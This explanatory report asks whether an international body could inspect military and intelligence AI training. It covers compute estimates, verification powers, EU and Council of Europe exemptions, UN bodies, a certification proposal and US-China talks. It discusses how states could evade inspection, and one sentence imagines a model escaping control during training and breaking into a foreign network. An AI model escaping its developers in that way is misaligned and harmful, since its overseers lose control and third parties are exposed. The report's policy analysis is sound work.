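# Whether an international AI body can inspect military and intelligence AI training

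## What inspecting a state's AI training would involve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models, and armed forces and intelligence services now use them for tasks ranging from paperwork to analyzing targets. Several groups of researchers have proposed an international body to check how the models are developed. Most of the proposals borrow from arms control, in that states would report their work and inspectors would visit to check it. A state's own military and intelligence work is harder to inspect, and most existing AI rules exclude it.

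No international body has the power to inspect military and intelligence AI training today. A future body could do so only to the extent that states agreed to let inspectors in or other states could compel them to. The usefulness of this power would depend on what inspectors were allowed to examine, who was doing the training, and whose computers they were using.

### How training works and what it leaves behind

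A frontier model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. A training program sets the weights. It gives the model a stretch of text, withholds the next word, compares the model's guess with the real word, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the same weights using chosen examples (fine-tuning) and scored attempts at tasks (reinforcement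 learning). The term "training run" covers all of these stages.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in FLOP (single operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. The six comes from the operations each weight requires for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which they counted as near the frontier in 2025.

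How long a training run takes depends on how many chips it uses. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If chips reach 40 percent of that rate, 2,000 of them would need about 58 days to match the total computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, and 16 would need about 20 years. This is why Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 H100 chips), roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

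A training run on thousands of chips is hard to hide completely. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, describes computing as the most promising thing to verify because it is physical and countable and because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Purchases and shipments leave records, and the chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling. They also need dense, fast cabling, since chips in a training run must constantly exchange their corrections to the weights. A run needs skilled people too, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide have the skills for frontier research. It also produces logs, which record the falling error rate, the hardware faults and the saved copies of the weights. An inspector would learn the most from the logs, but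 a host could edit them before the inspector arrived.

These traces reveal that heavy computing is going on and roughly how much, but very little about its purpose. Software can't be weighed or counted, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out, and a civilian model and a military one can look the same. The traces also shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a job that takes 2,000 chips today would take about 75 in three years.

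Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), since the same chips do both. During inference, the weights stay fixed and small groups of chips can serve different users without communicating with one another. Training requires communication across the whole cluster, so a meter on the cables might tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks like inference, with changes to the weights in between. Methods for showing what kind of work chips are doing, known as chip-use verification, are still immature.

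### The powers a body might hold

"Inspection" can mean anything from reading a form to switching off a data centre. The table lists these powers roughly from least to most intrusive, though a treaty could grant a later power without granting all the earlier ones.

| Power | What the body would do | What a classified site would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving declarations | Collect reports of sites, chip numbers and large training runs | The site's location and the size of the programme |
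| Remote monitoring | Read sealed meters for power use and traffic between chips | When runs start and stop, and any surge during a crisis |
| Routine inspection | Visit a declared facility on a schedule and compare it with the reports | Layout, suppliers, security arrangements, the identity of staff |
| Challenge inspection | Go at short notice to any site under suspicion, declared or not | Whatever else happens there, including work unrelated to AI |
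| Access to code, data and weights | Read the training program and logs, sample the data, test the model | Methods, secrets in the data, possibly the whole model |
| Orders to halt a run | Tell the state to stop | Little new information, but the state loses the final say over its own programme |

Declarations pose little risk to a company, but a military's would be harder to verify and more dangerous to make. In the arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm that supplies the computing confirms the notice before it releases the chips. The check works because developer and supplier are different parties. In a defence ministry's own data centre, the same government would be developer, supplier and host, so no independent party could confirm the declaration. The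 board also warns that location or computing capacity alone can reveal other strategic information. Disclosing a military site's location could help an adversary attack it.

The board describes remote monitoring with power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their readings, but cannot report on the content of the computation. A state hosting classified training would welcome that limit, though the readings would still show a rival when the site was active.

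Scher and colleagues expect that meters would not be enough at first and that inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips. For an intelligence service, that would mean having foreign inspectors on site more or less permanently. Rules of managed access, which let a host hide secrets irrelevant to the inspection, could make this less intrusive. They would matter most in a challenge inspection, where the site may have been built for some other purpose.

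Giving inspectors access to a model's weights is a bigger step than allowing any visit, because they could leave with a copy of the model, whereas missile inspectors can't leave with a missile. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone who has the copy can run the model.

The danger grows if the model was trained on secret documents. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, explains that US agencies have been wary of this because an outsider with the right prompts could extract the contents of those documents. Even inside an agency, such a model would break the rule that people see only what they need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whom German interviewed, imagines a colleague on the Iraq desk asking it for the real names of agents in Asia.

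Agencies usually address this with retrieval. The secret files stay in a separate library, and the system looks up only documents that the user has clearance to read. The model uses them to write its reply, and the system can then delete the exchange. The weights therefore hold no state secrets, so an inspector who tested them would learn about the company's product but nothing from the agency's files. How much a state risks revealing by opening the weights depends heavily on whether it trained the model on its secrets or only let the model look them up.

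An international body would need leverage to halt a training run. The board calls computing "excludable", meaning that someone can withhold it. A body with a say over licences or chip supplies could stop a developer that rents its computers, but a government that owns its chips could ignore an order to stop unless other states were prepared to enforce it.

### Four kinds of state involvement

State-run training is AI training that a military, intelligence service or other government body does itself or contracts out, including training on rented commercial computers. Much of what governments do with AI doesn't meet this definition, and there is less public evidence about training in which the state plays a larger role.

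The US military uses commercial AI models for both classified and unclassified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to deploy AI on networks that carry secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was not among them because it had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the department had refused. By September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers, including all the work on Maven, the military software system supplied by Palantir, the Pentagon's technology chief told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department's unclassified platform,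 GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.7 million users, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). OpenAI says that data from the platform does not train its public or commercial models.

In cases like these, the original training run took place in a company's data centre before the military received the model. A body with rights over companies could examine that run without entering a military base. On the classified network, it would find inference, the use of a trained model. The Pentagon replaced most of one supplier's models in little more than half a year, so a declared list of military models would soon be out of date.

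The public record shows a plan for contractors to adapt models on classified data, and contracts consistent with that plan. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the four firms had agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and military intelligence, and that these prototypes became the basis for tools now on classified networks.

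One document requested a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. It also reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation. The updated agreement still refers to mission-focused models, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*, but large parts of it are blacked out. None of this shows what data the companies used.

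The plan became public in March 2026, when a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Tests on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relies on the same original report, so it is not independent confirmation. An undated commentary from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, claims that fine-tuning already takes place in isolated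 government laboratories, but the available passage identifies no programme. It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun.

Chip counts would be a poor way to find out whether a state has fine-tuned a model on secret material. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of secret reports would leave the secrets in its weights, but would take only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the original run in the earlier example. That is about a day's raw arithmetic for 16 H100-equivalents. Counted separately from the original run, it falls far below 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start to monitor training.

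**A government training on rented chips.** The nearest documented case is civilian and public. The US Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. As part of this work, it is developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department intends to publish the weights and has invited outsiders to contribute to the training. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by November 2026 industry partners had committed $2.5 billion to the wider programme in computing, model access and similar support. The programme's 297 projects include some in national security, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

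That is suggestive, but it is not an example of a state renting chips for secret training. It is unclear whose chips Genesis-Science-1 uses, and a partner contributing computing is different from a state leasing it. A national security project also does not necessarily involve training a frontier model. None of these accounts shows a military or intelligence service training a frontier model on rented chips, and whether any does remains an open question.

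If a state rented chips for training, the provider would know who booked them, how many and for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's reporting scheme relies on this information, though the board also warns that developers can avoid location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A government could also classify the lease to keep its details from inspectors.

**A government training in its own secret facility.** There is no documented example. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that "large secret state-run AI facilities likely don't exist today", but added that this might change as governments grasped what was at stake. They make the point in passing, as a reason to act early, so it is more an informed guess than a finding. The concentrated chip supply supports it, since thousands of specialised chips are hard to buy unnoticed. But a well-hidden facility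 would not appear in the public record, so the lack of documented examples doesn't rule one out.

It remains unknown whether any government has built one since. Least is known about countries outside the United States. The American evidence comes from a disclosure lawsuit, official announcements and the trade press, and it doesn't show what China, Russia or any other country is doing. A secret facility would not be declared, so meters and routine visits would never reach it. Inspectors would first need a lead from satellite images, chip sales records or someone who had worked inside, and then the right to make a challenge inspection.

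## Existing AI rules and bodies that leave out defence and intelligence

Existing AI rules provide no basis for an international body to inspect military or intelligence AI training. Exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes defence rules from its count. Governments often don't publish these rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing rule is secret or doesn't exist.

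Some exemptions depend on what an AI system is for, and others on who builds it. This difference affects how much of a military model's history a civilian body could still examine.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use it there. Article 2(3) contains the military exemption, which has two parts. The first, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of organisation a state entrusts with the work. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

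The exemption therefore depends on purpose. A private contractor doing defence work is exempt just as an army would be, and the Act can cover a product when a hospital uses it but not when an army does. This is explicit in Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the article. In the text that DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, whether or not they modify it. The Act still covers a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, though this doesn't prevent armed forces from using it. A summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), describes the exempt systems as "designed" exclusively for the exempted purposes, but the article bases the exemption on how systems are marketed and used.

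Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the defence exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. The distinction matters because the Act still covers ordinary police work. The Commission wants officials to read the exemptions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But Article 2(3) does not specify who decides whether a purpose is exclusively military, a gap that Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* also raises.

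It is less clear whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model built only for defence. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is roughly a model plus the parts that let people use it, including an interface, according to European Commission guidance. Article 2(1), as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 2*, lists general-purpose models separately from systems, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for the two to be "set apart". Yet the military exemption mentions only systems, while the exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or models", as the summary in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) shows.

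On a literal reading, a company that sold a defence-only model to a European ministry would still have to meet the duties that have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The ministry could argue that the first part of Article 2(3) protects national security powers in general, not just in relation to AI systems. The text doesn't settle which reading is right.

A ministry that trained a model for its own use would have a stronger case that the Act's duties do not apply to it, because they fall on providers that place a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

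### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. According to the European Commission (2025), Article 3 excludes national security work on the understanding that states still follow international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. It excludes national defence outright, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence out of its remit.

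Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model to sift intercepted messages. The convention's rules don't bind the state in this work, so the state need not open it to the independent oversight body the convention otherwise requires. The understanding about human rights still applies, but the convention provides no inspector to check compliance. If the defence ministry trains the same model to choose military targets, the convention imposes no conditions. A military intelligence service could plausibly claim either exclusion.

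Critics object mainly to the national security clause. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any type of entity, so it would also cover contractors. During the drafting, the civil society group ECNL (2023) pointed out that older human rights treaties let a state restrict rights for national security, but only under clear laws and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A state therefore has to justify each restriction under those treaties, which it would not have to do under an exemption.

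The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This third exclusion may matter more for inspecting training, because most training happens before a model is available. Even a civilian company's training run could therefore fall outside the convention.

### The UN panel and dialogue

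In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days. Neither has the power to demand documents or visit a site. The panel is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief on verification the previous section described.

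The military exclusion is in the resolution's preamble, and it grew stronger during the negotiations. An early draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft included the statement that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, the text had extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted that version without a vote.

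The final wording excludes military AI but doesn't mention intelligence or national security. Read literally, it would let the panel discuss a civilian intelligence agency's models, though the panel could use only published research. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

### A proposal to certify how states regulate civilian AI

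*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for a civilian-only body with real leverage. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The plan is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can ban airlines based in countries that fall short.

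The organisation would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. In the proposal's sketch of these standards, each country would require licences to develop and deploy models above a set amount of training compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP; to run a company that trains such models; and to operate a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed projects and report customers who train frontier models.

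Each country would then write the standards into law and supervise its own companies. The organisation would certify a country after checking that its law met the standards and that its regulator could enforce the law. The organisation's staff would not normally examine a leading company's code or weights. The proposal uses this arrangement because international inspectors with that access could leak the technology. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

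In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly and might eventually inspect them. He sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. The agency he prefers would learn more about each training run, but it would also hold more secrets that a rival could steal.

Participating countries would penalise uncertified countries by refusing to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. An import ban would hurt a country whose companies sell AI abroad, but would have little effect on a military programme that sells nothing. A chip ban could hurt both, since armies also need chips.

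The paper suggests making these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each government is tempted to leave it to the others. If the bans were already in national law, they would apply unless a government acted to stop them. But if a few large markets left, others could drop the bans too. The paper argues that trade law permits such measures through its exceptions for safety and essential security, though it acknowledges that it is only arguable that these exceptions cover how a product was made, rather than the product itself. It also concedes that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods.

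Trager and colleagues left out military AI even though they considered it risky and expected military competition to be fiercer than commercial competition. They wanted governments to pursue controls on military and civilian AI in parallel, but addressed civilian AI first because companies were building most of the leading models, domestic regulation was already under way, and arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They also expected civilian rules to influence military AI indirectly, since armed forces build on civilian technology.

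### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company in the EU trains a model with 100 billion weights and sells it to businesses. A defence ministry then buys a copy, moves it to a classified cluster and trains it further on a billion tokens of secret reports. The ministry will use the resulting model only for military planning. The table shows how the three existing texts and the certification proposal would treat each step.

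| Rules | The company trains the model | The company sells it to businesses | The ministry continues the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider duties depend on the model reaching the market | Apply to the company | Exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly exempt as research and development | Applies through national measures | Exempt as national defence |
| UN panel and dialogue | May discuss published research | May discuss published research | Outside their mandate |
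| Proposed International AI Organization | National regulator licenses the run | Licensing and trade rules apply | Outside the scheme |

The AI Act stops covering the ministry's copy of the model when the ministry takes it for exclusively military use, even before it changes any weights. The company still has duties for the commercial version, so a regulator could continue to ask how the company trained it. The Council of Europe convention also stops applying to the ministry's copy at the handover. If the buyer were a civilian intelligence agency, the convention's national security clause would apply, along with its understanding about human rights. The UN bodies could discuss the company's model but not its military use, and they could not inspect anything at any stage.

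The certification proposal sets no single point at which its coverage ends, because it defines "civilian" in two ways. One passage treats all AI as civilian except AI built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. By that definition, the ministry's copy stays civilian until the ministry starts training it. Elsewhere, the proposal bases the distinction on what the technology is used for, so the copy would leave the scheme on delivery. The difference would matter if the company did the further training itself under a defence contract. The work would clearly be military by its use, but it is debatable whether it would be "under the direct authority of the state".

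Deleting the military exemption alone wouldn't bring the ministry's work into the licensing scheme. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the further training takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the proposed threshold of 10²⁴. Even training on a trillion tokens of secret reports would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, still below the threshold. A regulator would have to count the further training together with the company's original run, or set a separate rule for changes to models that already exceed the threshold.

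The company's transfer of the model to the ministry might leave a record outside the classified cluster. Regulators in the proposed scheme would control the copying and export of weights and could restrict fine-tuning, so the company might need their permission to hand the model over. But the regulator and the ministry could belong to the same government, which would have little reason to show the record to anyone else.

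### What a civilian-only body could achieve

Trager and colleagues cite aviation as evidence that governments can agree on civilian rules quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created the aviation agency in about a month. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries' controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues accept that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

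These are favourable comparisons. The major powers had a common interest in safe air travel, whereas the paper acknowledges that their interests in AI diverge and that some might use monitoring to learn about a rival's companies. The UN resolution is more recent evidence that governments will accept an AI body that excludes military work. But that body has no power over anyone, so the resolution doesn't show that they would accept one that could trigger trade bans.

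The argument that a civilian body would still reach most AI development is stronger. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that US companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against $3 billion from the US government. The figures are old, but the documented military uses in the previous section fit the same pattern, with companies training the models and the Pentagon then deploying them. A civilian body could have required checks on the original training runs, including tests for dangerous capabilities, before the models entered a classified network. Those checks would have covered most of the computation but missed anything the military added later.

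This advantage depends on companies staying in the lead, and the authors wrote that private industry dominated "at least for now". If governments began to train their own frontier models, the body's coverage would shrink without any country breaking a rule. The body would also do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's secret military programme, since that programme would be exempt.

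Military training could also go uninspected in data centres that do civilian work. If a licensed data centre with 2,000 H100 chips spends 60 percent of the year on civilian work and the rest on military work, inspectors have no right to ask about the 146 military days. At the rate used in the previous section, that is enough time for two training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Inspectors could confirm that every civilian run had a licence without learning about two military runs on the same chips.

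### Relabelling a civilian project

A government could also openly take a project out of a civilian scheme by declaring the project military. It might do this to protect real secrets or to spare a favoured company the delay and cost of safety tests. The company could sign a defence contract and keep the same staff, chips and training program. Often only the government would know whether the declaration was true, and an inspector who asked for proof would be asking to see exempt work.

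The AI Act limits this tactic in one respect. Its exemption covers only exclusively military purposes, so a company that later sold a relabelled system to civilian customers would bring it back under the Act. The certification proposal has a weaker safeguard. Its import rule requires a product's AI to have been trained in a certified country, and a military training run in such a country appears to qualify. To close this gap, the standards would have to require a full civilian review before any product of an exempt run went on sale, though this would still not cover models that stayed in government hands.

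A register of chips could make large-scale relabelling visible. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring one that gives each piece of advanced AI hardware a unique identity number, and note that information about such inputs might later help to govern military AI. If governments also registered military chips, at least as a national total, other countries could see how much computing had moved to exempt military use. A transfer of 50,000 chips would stand out, but the register wouldn't show what the chips were doing and would miss small jobs like the ministry's further training.

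Governments could also draw the exemption more narrowly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre for sensitive checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. If the exemption covered only weapons and other equipment in the field, large training runs would remain open to checks no matter who ordered them, and relabelling a run as military would no longer exempt it.

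## What the United States, China and other governments have accepted and refused

Governments would have to agree to an exemption that narrow, and so far they have agreed to much less. During 2025 and 2026 they accepted non-binding principles on military AI, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. None of these arrangements lets an outsider verify what a state is training. The United States has rejected international control of AI in principle. China supports international AI bodies but insists on respect for national sovereignty.

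### The A Coruña summit

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of military AI. Only 35 endorsed its final text, and the United States and China were not among them, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

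The text sets out 20 principles, none of them legally binding. It affirms that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and it encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. It also encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI at home, "where consistent with national security".

That last principle falls far short of inspection. It covers how a government supervises its own armed forces, such as which office approves a new system, and each government decides what national security allows it to share. A defence ministry that had fine-tuned a model on secret reports could describe its approval process in full without mentioning the model.

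Many of the countries present would not endorse even this. About 60 had endorsed looser texts at each of the earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both texts, but China endorsed only the first. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies, even non-binding ones. If she is right, some governments are reluctant to accept specific commitments even when no one has proposed inspections.

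The Netherlands was one of the smaller states that signed. Its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but neither holds back because each fears that the other will cheat. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The A Coruña text includes no verification, which is the usual way out of such a dilemma because a state that can see its rival's restraint has less reason to abandon its own.

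### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made their own arrangements to discuss it. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. In September 2026, during a round of talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks, and neither runs a ministry responsible for military AI.

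Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the talks left out US controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The official Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

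President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met at the White House a few days later. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It also promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

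The Chinese account was less specific. In the passages quoted by War on the Rocks (2026), a US national security publication, China said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. Days later a Chinese spokesperson repeated that China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By late November the Chinese press was also treating the incident channel as agreed. A photo caption in Caixin's opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), lists the channel alongside the dialogue.

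Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also said both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. In the version quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the work had begun at Trump's direction.

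American officials could exchange good practice on testing by explaining how they test a model for hacking ability, without revealing which models they had tested or how the models performed. Bessent also spoke of tests before release, and a military model may never be released.

The incident channel could in principle carry reports about a classified programme, but only if the government running the programme chose to send them. If a military laboratory in either country lost control of a model during training and the model broke into a foreign network, the laboratory's own government would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and how much to disclose. The other government could ask questions but would have no right to see the training logs or visit the site. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI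 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

War on the Rocks stresses that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other, rather than arms control. The best-known example is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and President Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election.

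These precedents show that a line of communication can be useful between governments that distrust each other, but also that a government can easily abandon a voluntary measure. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

It is unclear whether the meeting promised for November took place or what came of it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from shortly beforehand, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and Caixin still described it as upcoming on 24 November. Going by Bessent's description of the agenda, a successful meeting might have produced shared testing methods or rules for the incident channel, but not access to either country's training.

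### An unwritten understanding on human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He added that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

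The evidence for this understanding is thin. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the Xinhua news agency, Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that "AI remains under human control". Those words are consistent with Bessent's account but don't mention military decisions. The two countries agreed in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend an existing commitment to a much wider range of decisions.

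Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do to be "involved", since even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in some sense.

The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even a precise and verified version would reveal little about training. An inspector would examine how commanders approve operations. A government could secretly train the world's most capable model and still comply fully, as long as a person approved each major action the model recommended.

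After the summit, Trump spoke more favorably about regulation than he had before. He announced "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times. He also rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He gave no further details of the guardrails and did not suggest that foreign inspectors would enforce them.

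### Objections to international control

The United States made its clearest refusal at a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. That refusal would cover an international inspectorate with power over training.

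The administration has held this position since. A VOA report from late November 2026 quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. In Shenzhen that month, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

The United States objects to outside control of AI, not to verification itself. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban with the help of an AI verification system. On its own, the United States also tries to limit China's AI training. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on exporting AI chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the dialogue with China, wrote the new rule with the National Security Council,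 according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The United States can change such a rule whenever it likes and doesn't have to open its own data centres to inspection in return.

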